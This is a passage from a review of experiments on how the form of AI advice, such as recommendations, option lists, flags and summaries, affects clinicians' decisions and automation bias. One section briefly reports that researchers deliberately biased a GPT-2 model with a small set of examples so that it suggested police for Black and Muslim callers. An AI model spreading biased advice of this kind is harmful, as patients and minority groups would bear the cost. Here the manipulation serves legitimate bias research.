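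Whether a recommendation does more good than harm depends on the aid's accuracy, the clinician's skill, and how much the form of the advice changes what she does. A simple model combines these. As before, *p* is the share of cases that the aid gets right. Working alone, the clinician would be correct in a share *q*₁ of those cases, and in a share *q*₀ of the cases that the aid gets wrong. *q*₀ is often lower than *q*₁, because cases that are hard for software tend to be hard for people too. The chances that she adopts the aid's right and wrong answers, *r* and *w* in the earlier formula for total errors, are now *r*₁ and *r*₀. If she does not adopt the aid's answer, she decides as she would have alone.

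When the aid is right, she is correct if she adopts its answer, and also if she ignores it but gets there by herself. When the aid is wrong, she is correct only if she ignores it and then decides well. The share of cases in which clinician and aid together reach the right answer is therefore

*p* × [*r*₁ + (1 − *r*₁) × *q*₁] + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₀) × *q*₀.

Unlike the earlier formula, this one gives credit to a doctor who ignores good advice and still chooses well.

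In this invented example, *q*₁ is 0.8 and *q*₀ is 0.6. With a recommendation, the doctor adopts right answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.5. With an option list, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1.

| Aid is right in | Doctor alone | With option list | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of cases | 72.0% correct | 74.4% | 69.6% |
| 75% of cases | 75.0% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
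| 90% of cases | 78.0% | 84.6% | 89.4% |

The recommendation does better than the list when the aid is right more than 75% of the time, and worse when it is right less often. The tie at 75% in the earlier example is a coincidence. On these numbers, a recommendation is better than no software only if it is right in more than about 65% of cases, so a doctor whose aid is right 60% of the time would do better without it. The threshold for the list is about 43%.

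Switching from the list to the recommendation raises both adoption rates by 0.4. Adopting more right answers helps only where the doctor would otherwise have been wrong, so the gain is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08 for each case the aid gets right. For each case the aid gets wrong, the loss is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, because a wrong answer does harm only where she would otherwise have been right. The loss is three times the gain, so the list and the recommendation tie when the aid is right three times as often as it is wrong.

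By the same reasoning, recommendations help better doctors less. Take a specialist with *q*₁ of 0.95 and *q*₀ of 0.8, and keep the adoption rates the same. The recommendation has to be right 94% of the time to do as well as the list. For a trainee with *q*₁ of 0.5 and *q*₀ of 0.3, it has to be right only about 38% of the time. The trainee would probably also adopt more of the wrong answers, which would raise her figure. Even so, a single display rule for all of a product's users is unlikely to suit both.

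### When some errors are worse than others

The break-even accuracy changes if the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose that following wrong advice typically does three times as much damage as missing right advice. This might be true of software for choosing antibiotics if some of its mistakes cause severe allergic reactions. The loss from each wrong case is then nine times the gain from each right case, so the recommendation has to be right 90% of the time to match the list.

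If missing right advice is three times as harmful as following wrong advice, the accuracy at which the two displays do equal harm falls to 50%. Software that advises immediate treatment for suspected meningitis could be such a case, since a few unnecessary doses of antibiotic usually do far less harm than a missed infection. The case for an option list therefore depends on both the clinical task and the software's accuracy, and a product may need different displays for different tasks.

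Weighing errors in this way also helps explain the advice from the icing study. If a wrong response to ice can destroy an aircraft, a designer might reasonably demand near-perfect accuracy before installing a command display. Some medical decisions carry a comparable danger if the response is wrong, though many carry less.

### Real numbers for the model

An older experiment reports nearly all the inputs the model requires, although it compares an aid with no aid rather than two forms of advice. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes it in *Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates did simplified flying tasks in which they had to respond to 100 events. Half had an automated monitor that told them what to do. It was right on 88 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the monitor could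 fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

The students with the monitor averaged 88.7 correct responses overall, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.2 for the students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one.

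Splitting the totals by whether the monitor was right shows how both can be true. The monitor raised the average score from 71.9 to 83.0 on the 88 events it got right and lowered it from 11.8 to 5.6 on the other 12. If we treat its silence as advice to do nothing, these figures correspond to an *r*₁ of about 0.69 and an *r*₀ of about 0.52, close to the invented values for a recommendation. If students behaved the same way with a less accurate monitor, it would have to be right on about 80% of events to be better than no monitor.

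They might not behave the same way. How much people rely on an aid depends on what they think of it, and they may misjudge it. The students estimated that about 82% of the monitor's instructions were right, but the true figure was 94%. Although they underrated the monitor, they followed most of its wrong instructions, so a warning that software is fallible may not protect patients much.

### What the model leaves out

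The model assumes that the doctor is just as likely to adopt advice when she knows the answer as when she is guessing. If she turns to the software mainly when she is unsure, its mistakes will harm her decisions less and its correct advice will help them more, so a recommendation would look better than it does in the table. But she may not be this selective, since the pilots in the icing study followed the aid even though they had good evidence of their own.

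It also ignores the rest of the list. A second or third option may remind the doctor of something she had not considered. If that raised her accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7 on cases the aid gets wrong, the tie would move from 75% to about 80%. A list without the right option could instead lower her accuracy by making her think she had seen every reasonable choice.

Attention is harder to add to the model, because an aid can change how well people work without it. The students who missed the unannounced events had stopped watching the gauges closely; they had not followed any instruction. In the model, *q*₁ and *q*₀ would therefore fall as soon as the software arrives, whatever it displays. The model also leaves out the benefit of saved time, because it counts only the patient in front of the doctor. A recommendation that saves her two minutes gives her two more minutes for other patients. The experiments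 give little sign of this benefit, however. Skitka found that the monitor did not improve the students' performance on a separate steering task, and Friesen and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between their three displays.

Skill can fade over years, far longer than any of these experiments lasted. A doctor who always follows recommendations gets less practice choosing treatments. As her skill declines, the tie moves down, so recommendations look increasingly favourable under the model. By then she may depend on them, and her patients will be worse off whenever they are wrong or unavailable.

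### From the cockpit to the ward

Researchers disagree about how well the laboratory findings apply even to nuclear plant operators, pilots' closest counterparts in industry. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested experienced operators in a full control room simulator and found no sign that more automation made them worse at handling failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the failures were in the plant's equipment, while the software supporting the operators kept working. This is a strong objection, because the experiment could not show what happens when the software is wrong. Wickens and colleagues also noted that eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.

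Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex work, and call its relevance to such work an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in complex systems from simple experiments. *Impact of Automation*, a study of rail signalling, adds to the uncertainty. Balfe and colleagues found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, although a middle level offered much of the benefit.

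Medicine differs from flying in ways that could make recommendations either safer or more dangerous. Most ward decisions allow more time than an icing emergency, and a pharmacist or nurse may catch a bad order before it reaches the patient. The best route around a storm can also be measured, whereas two good doctors may choose different antibiotics for the same woman with pneumonia. An experiment that counts only one answer as correct can therefore exaggerate the harm of a recommendation that leads doctors to another acceptable treatment.

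However, a pilot who responds wrongly to ice usually finds out within seconds. A doctor may never learn that a patient did badly after going home, so she has less chance to discover when the software is unreliable. She may also have less independent evidence. The pilots could feel how the aircraft was flying, and the students had gauges that were never wrong. If the hospital's record omits a severe penicillin allergy, the doctor and the software may both be relying on that record. She would then have to ask the patient to discover the mistake, whether the software gave her an option list or a summary.

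## Clinician experiments that changed the form of the advice

Several research groups have run medical versions of the icing experiment, giving clinicians similar advice in different forms and comparing their decisions. In nearly all of these experiments, nothing happens to the patient until the clinician acts, so the main difference is how the advice is displayed. The cases are written or recorded, so the results concern clinicians' decisions rather than patients' health.

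### Flags and recommendations in mental health crises

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an early experiment, reported the most encouraging result for descriptive output. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

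One group decided without AI. The other four received advice from a version of the language model GPT-2, which the researchers had deliberately biased for two of them. It took only 2,000 short example sentences to make the model suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

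Without AI, clinicians showed no sign of treating the men differently by race or religion. With biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither statistically significant.

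Flags might produce this result because they leave clinicians free to judge each warning on its merits, or because clinicians ignore them. The next table shows how strongly each kind of advice influenced decisions, using odds ratios that compare calls where the model suggested the police with calls where it did not. A value of 1 means no influence.

| | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
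|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 20% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to about 41%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise it to about 28%.

The non-experts seem to have ignored the flags, since neither of their figures differs significantly from 1. They were not harmed by the biased flags, but they also got no detectable benefit from the unbiased ones. The clinicians seem to have done better, following the unbiased flags to some extent and disregarding the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable.

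That would be close to ideal behaviour, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is of borderline statistical significance, based on a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. By the same method, switching from biased recommendations to biased flags clearly reduced the religious disparity among clinicians, but the effect on the racial disparity was unclear. Some of the 1.57 may also reflect agreement rather than influence, because an unbiased model tends to flag calls that would worry a clinician anyway.

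Unbiased flags also appeared to influence clinicians less than unbiased recommendations did. The experiment can't show whether patients would have been worse off as a result, because the researchers measured whether decisions varied with race and religion and had no standard for which decisions were right. Stating a man's race outright may also have put participants on their guard. Because participants had only two possible responses, the experiment provides little evidence about option lists.

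### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, did have a standard for judging whether decisions were right. They tested 35 clinicians from six US health systems: surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors, and advanced practice providers. Each worked through 12 recorded cases, adapted from difficult, mostly borderline cases of injured children at a hospital in Washington, D.C. A voice reported the child's injuries and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and the participant then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding what the child needed. The researchers scored two decisions per case, one on blood transfusion and one on brain surgery.

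Three of the cases had no AI. Three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, plus a recommendation on each of the two interventions after the voice finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI, a statistically significant improvement. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, which was not significant. The odds with the summary and recommendation were 1.44 times as high as with the summary alone, which was also not significant. The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians a summary and recommendation over no AI, but does not establish whether adding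 the recommendation is better than giving the summary alone.

The timing of the answers makes the advantage of the recommendation harder to interpret.

| When the participant settled on an answer | No AI | Summary | Summary and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the voice was still reporting | 56% correct | 55% | 64% |
| Afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical until the voice finished, yet answers given before then were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Part of the gap arises because a participant who dropped a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation moves from the first row to the second, but too few people did this to explain all of it. Chance or differences between the cases may have made the recommendation look better than it was.

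Participants' responses after a recommendation appeared are more informative. When the recommendation was correct, they changed a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times. When it was wrong, they changed a right answer to a wrong one twice and kept a right answer 29 times. Wrong advice did very little visible damage, but participants often failed to benefit from correct advice. In a third of the decisions, the participant had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

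Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted this kind of help. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think", while a surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". Several feared legal trouble or friction with colleagues if they overruled the software.

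Few participants had such worries about the summary, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". But another resident pointed out that it could draw attention to the wrong finding. If clinicians regard a summary as fact, they may check it less carefully than a recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that designers prompt clinicians to question the summary, for instance by showing which information is still missing.

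### Critiques in the blood bank

Many of the trauma providers had decided before the recommendation arrived, so for them it worked much like a critique. A true critiquing system responds to the user's own answer. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers such systems well suited to open-ended problems, where nobody can program in all the relevant knowledge, and to users who are unwilling to give up the decision. A program that warned the doctor against amoxicillin would only need to detect a bad choice, not identify the best antibiotic for the woman with pneumonia.

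*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested a critiquing program on a laboratory task. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack donated red cells, and a mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion. She checks which test cells the blood reacts with and infers which antibodies would explain the pattern.

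One group of technologists worked through four cases with the critiquing program, and another worked through them with no decision support. The group with the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005).

This is strong evidence that critiques can help, but the study compared them only with no help. A program that listed the antibodies at the start might have done as well or better, at least on cases it could solve. Critiques also come later than such an answer would, and that timing may matter as much as their form.

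### Evidence for and against, with no answer

Miller uses the term *evaluative AI* for systems that give evidence for and against several possibilities. The usual alternative is to recommend one answer and then justify it with an explanation. Miller objects that this makes the user judge both the patient and the software at once. With evaluative AI, the clinician chooses which possibilities to explore, which is supposed to fit the way people naturally form, test and revise hunches.

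One way to put a number on the evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) uses in a demonstration on images of skin lesions. For a finding *e* and a diagnosis *h*, the standard formula is

weight = log [ P(*e* if *h* is true) / P(*e* if *h* is false) ].

A pigment pattern four times as common in melanoma as in other lesions would have a positive weight for melanoma, and a pattern half as common would have a negative weight. The user sees the findings for and against melanoma and has to combine them with everything else she knows about the patient.

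*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who saw evidence for and against each possibility made better decisions than people who received a recommendation, and took about as long. The experiment measured decisions by the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The people who saw evidence also relied less on wrong advice. Here too, though, people made less use of good advice when the software gave no answer.

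A later experiment was less favourable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the British public to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without extra information, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received a plain recommendation.

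The recommendations changed the kind of mistake people made. Benk and Miller measured this with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone tells yes from no from how much evidence she needs before saying yes. If *H* is the share of true cases she detects and *F* the share of false ones she wrongly accepts, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and threshold = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

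where *Z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve.

Two hypothetical doctors each assess 100 patients with sepsis and 100 without. The first detects 50 of the cases and raises 10 false alarms. The second detects 90 and raises 50 false alarms. Both are right about 140 of the 200 patients, and both have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28. But the first has a threshold of +0.64 and misses 50 patients with sepsis, while the second has a threshold of −0.64 and misses 10. A study that reported only accuracy would not show this difference.

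In the experiment, every design that included a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying yes, even when they could also explore other interpretations. Evidence alone left the threshold close to where it was without AI. The shift, which Benk and Miller regard as a hidden bias, was not necessarily for the worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them only part of the way towards neutral. A lower threshold may well be safer for a disease such as meningitis.

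There is much less evidence from clinicians. While designing their trauma display, Mastrianni and colleagues tried a layout inspired by Miller that separated the evidence for an intervention from the evidence against it. Six of the nine physicians they interviewed said they preferred layouts that highlighted abnormal and changing values.

Sporsem and colleagues spent 18 months with a Norwegian team whose software predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The three clinicians came to trust it once a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment. But the team tested it on only nine infants, and could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care, so the study could not show whether evaluative AI improves decisions. The clinicians' trust does not show this either, because clinicians can trust a tool that misleads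 them.

### How lists steer choices

Option lists are easier to study in routine practice because some products already use them. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which an AI gave the clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose the top item in 60.9% of visits, another item on the list in 23.3%, and something else in 15.8%.

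So the clinicians did not simply treat the list as a recommendation of its top item. But we cannot tell from the figures whether they chose well. The top item may usually have been right, and the clinicians' choices are not an independent check on the list because they had seen it before deciding.

A list can also be more persuasive than a single suggestion. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two written cases, with no AI involved. In one, a patient with chronic back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid, and an alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead. 30.5% of physicians switched to a suggested drug when the alert named one, compared with 56.4% when it named two, three or four. In the other case, about referral for hip surgery, the corresponding figures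 were 57.5% and 67.8%.

Random choice does not explain this well. It would make switching more common with each extra drug, but four drugs had no more effect than two. Perhaps clinicians took several drugs of one kind as a stronger endorsement of that kind. The result is also the opposite of what Redelmeier and Shafir reported in a well-known 1995 study, where a second alternative made physicians more likely to stay with their existing plan.

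Altinger and colleagues showed that lists influence physicians' choices, but they could not show that lists prevent mistakes, because all the listed drugs were reasonable. A list of three unsuitable drugs might influence physicians just as much. A software maker could also satisfy a rule against single answers by listing near-duplicates, and end up influencing physicians more than a single recommendation would.

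### One treatment, several, or treatments to avoid

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of an option list with a recommendation. The study tested 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. Each physician chose a treatment plan for the next four hours for each of four to six patients with sepsis, selecting from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

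The AI looked up the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database and compared death rates under different treatments. In a check on the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations appeared to improve on what the doctors had actually done. That advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case, and the researchers deliberately chose complex cases for the experiment. Each physician received the AI's advice in one of three forms:

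- the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death;
- two or three low-risk treatments to consider, always including that one;
- one to three high-risk treatments to avoid.

Every physician also decided one case without AI. Five experienced specialists, who had not seen the AI's output, rated every possible plan. A decision counted as optimal if it received the highest rating for that patient.

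| Form of advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Only the difference between the recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. The recommendation's lead over the options to consider could be due to chance (p = 0.14), as could its lead over no AI (p = 0.077). So the experiment does not establish that a single recommendation is better than a list of options to consider.

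This is still a poor result for the list, because the AI's advice was bad in these cases, which is when a list ought to help most. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less directive advice to curb over-reliance, partly because of the trial by Altinger and colleagues, although that trial included no bad advice. The share of physicians who chose a treatment named by the AI rose from 15.6% without AI to 38.5% with the list. The rise did not differ significantly between good and bad advice, so the list seems to have drawn physicians towards the treatments it named whether or not they were good.

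The single recommendation also raised the share of physicians choosing the named treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%. But many others chose a neighbouring plan, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different decision on vasopressors. The share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was bad and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The difference between these changes was highly significant. After bad advice, neighbouring plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the recommendation.

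Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. The break-even model does not include it, because in that model a doctor either adopts the advice or decides as she would have alone. At the model's invented adoption rates, recommendations this inaccurate should have caused harm, but the physicians who received one did at least as well as those without AI.

Earlier work by members of the same group makes adaptation plausible. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the clinicians who found a sepsis AI most useful treated its advice as one more piece of evidence. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud about sepsis cases and found that different kinds of AI information prompted different steps in their reasoning, such as considering an alternative or resolving a contradiction. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison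 and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments miss such effects when they record only whether a clinician accepted or rejected the advice. They also warn that results for an AI in one role, such as an adviser, may not apply to another, such as an alarm.

It is less clear why a list would discourage adaptation. A single treatment may take little time to read and so leave physicians more attention for the patient. Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, five had received the recommendation. A physician who received the list found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". These are only a few comments, and the researchers added the analysis of neighbouring plans after they had seen the main result, so the explanation needs its own test.

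Telling physicians which options to avoid leaves them free to choose among the rest, but it can steer them away from a good treatment. When the AI wrongly warned against one, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Twenty-three physicians in the group shown options to avoid said they would rather see what to do.

The wording of the recommendation may have mattered too. Physicians read on the screen that the AI had "identified a treatment plan you may want to consider" and that the plan had the lowest death rate among similar patients. That is much gentler than "start levofloxacin" or "you should call for police help", and physicians might adapt a blunt instruction less freely. The sample was mostly academic lung specialists who had agreed to take part in research on AI, and expert ratings are only an indirect measure of patient survival.

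The results also don't settle how well a *prediction set* would work, which is a list whose length varies so that it contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. A long set would signal high uncertainty. The sepsis list never had more than three items, however high the AI's uncertainty, and it could not include conditional plans such as giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor only if that failed. A busy doctor might learn little from a set long enough to be reliable in such cases.

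### Good advice lost and bad advice resisted

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some answers changed for the worse, but changes for the better outnumbered them by nearly five to one.

The physicians also judged whether the model's citations supported its answers. When they thought the citations did, they adopted 77% of its correct advice, compared with 34% otherwise. But they also resisted only 35% of its incorrect advice, compared with 92% otherwise.

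If the citations caused these differences, they raised the adoption of good advice by 43 percentage points and of bad advice by 57. In that case, they would prevent more errors than they caused only if the model had at least four chances to correct a physician for every three chances to mislead one. The citations may not have been the cause, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may rate its citation more highly. Even so, the pattern is a reason for caution about any rule, such as the FDA's, that relies on showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, because supporting evidence can also make wrong advice more convincing.

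The experiments with flags had similar results. The less directive form weakened the influence of biased advice and probably of unbiased advice too. Only the clinicians in the hotline experiment may have distinguished biased from unbiased advice, and that result is borderline. In the trauma and sepsis experiments, where researchers knew which decisions were right, clinicians decided correctly most often with the recommendation, though not clearly more often than with the summary or the list.

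These experiments give little support to the idea that an option list by itself protects patients from bad advice. The sepsis list did not make physicians noticeably more selective, and the back pain alert changed more prescriptions when it named several drugs. The experiments also don't show that recommendations are safe in general, because the trauma recommendations were mostly right and came late, and the sepsis recommendations were gently worded and went to specialists.

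Researchers can also overlook ignored good advice more easily than followed bad advice. When a doctor follows a bad recommendation, her decision matches the software's mistake, but when she ignores a good one, she seems to be simply using her own judgement unless someone has established the right answer beforehand. The hotline experiment had no established right answers, so it could show that flags limited the effect of a biased model but not how many useful warnings people ignored.

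## Clinician experiments with wrong advice, and attempts to limit its effect

Qazi and colleagues tested whether a language model's errors mislead trained physicians who are free to ignore its advice. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional references, or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

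*Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's registration, describes the scoring. For each case, physicians gave three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, then named a top diagnosis and up to three next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
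| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the cases had none. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without them, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. The errors misled the physicians even though the task required them to write down the evidence against each diagnosis, which is the kind of reflection that designers hope to prompt.

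Every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show whether physicians without it would have done worse. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Few of the studies looked at training or knowledge of AI. In those that did, teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and greater knowledge either made no difference to their performance or worsened it.

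The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. An earlier trial by Qazi's team suggests they might have done worse without AI. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, physicians with the same amount of training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. The two trials may have differed in their cases and participants, so the 73.3% and the 43% may not be comparable. But a model that is wrong half the time could still, in principle, help doctors who find the cases very hard.

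### Wrong advice from any source

The drop in scores may not be specific to AI. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and that error would not be automation bias.

To settle this, researchers would need two more groups of physicians, both told that the recommendations came from a human, such as a senior colleague. One group would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, and the other would receive the correct ones. If the planted errors lowered scores by 14 points under either attribution, the physicians were responding to inaccurate information in general. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to ChatGPT but by only 5 when attributed to the colleague, the attribution to ChatGPT made them more persuasive.

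*Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, came close to this design. Radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine made diagnoses using advice that was sometimes wrong and supposedly came from an AI or a person. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The supposed source did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Jackson and colleagues also describe two studies in which clinicians who were wary of AI accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a human.

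These results suggest that wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its stated source, but the experiments varied only the label given to the source. A chatbot also answers every question immediately and at length, and it seldom hesitates as an unsure colleague would. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Such a test would have to vary the style of the advice as well as its label.

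Whether to call the effect automation bias is partly a question of terminology. If AI misleads a doctor, the patient is no better off because a textbook might have misled the doctor too. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since warnings about AI will do little if people generally believe what they read.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

Some doctors who agree with a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake alone. The strictest measure of automation bias therefore counts only cases in which the clinician was right at first, the software was wrong, and the clinician changed to a wrong answer. In a 2012 review of studies of older decision support, Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11%.

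Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. If a pathologist wrongly estimates that a sample is above 25%, the test may miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

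In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, experts changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. In 29, they corrected a wrong answer after correct advice. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good on the question that decides whether the DNA test is usable. A study that reported only average error would have missed this, because the experts' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

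The experts rarely copied the AI's number. Their final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. A pathologist who would have said 20% alone, and who sees an AI estimate of 40%, might settle on 30%, which is still over the cutoff. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who adapted bad advice often ended up with a good plan, but adapting advice is less useful when, as in this example, a compromise can itself be the mistake.

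The experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. They changed right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference, which could be due to chance because the cases were so few and the errors so varied. They did find a significant increase in how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimates when time was short, so larger errors under time pressure are plausible.

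The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so it is not the chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert. That chance is much higher, as two other studies show. In the experiment with citations described earlier, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI.

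| Task | Right answers overturned by wrong advice, as a share of all assisted decisions | As a share of decisions where the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour cell estimates | 6.8% | Not reported |
| Lung pathology | 0.2% | At least 31% |
| Dermatology questions | 2.3% | 35% |

The 31% is a lower limit calculated from the published counts. The lung AI was wrong in about 120 of the assisted diagnoses. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 of these, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the pathologist had been right alone, and in 12 of them the pathologist switched to the AI's wrong answer.

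In both studies, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the right answers it contradicted. As far as these figures show, the pathologists were no better at resisting wrong advice than the dermatology physicians. Overall harm was ten times smaller in the lung study mainly because the AI was seldom wrong, and the cases it got wrong were usually ones the pathologists also got wrong on their own.

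### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

Radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did far worse than the dermatology physicians. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Unlike the dermatology physicians, the radiologists had not committed to an answer before they saw the advice. That might explain the difference, but the researchers had also made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

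Asking the doctor to decide first is a popular safeguard. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared it with showing the AI's advice first. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the physician answered. In the other, the physician answered first using conventional resources, then pasted the answer into the system and could revise it. The AI also produced a synthesis listing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticising each diagnosis.

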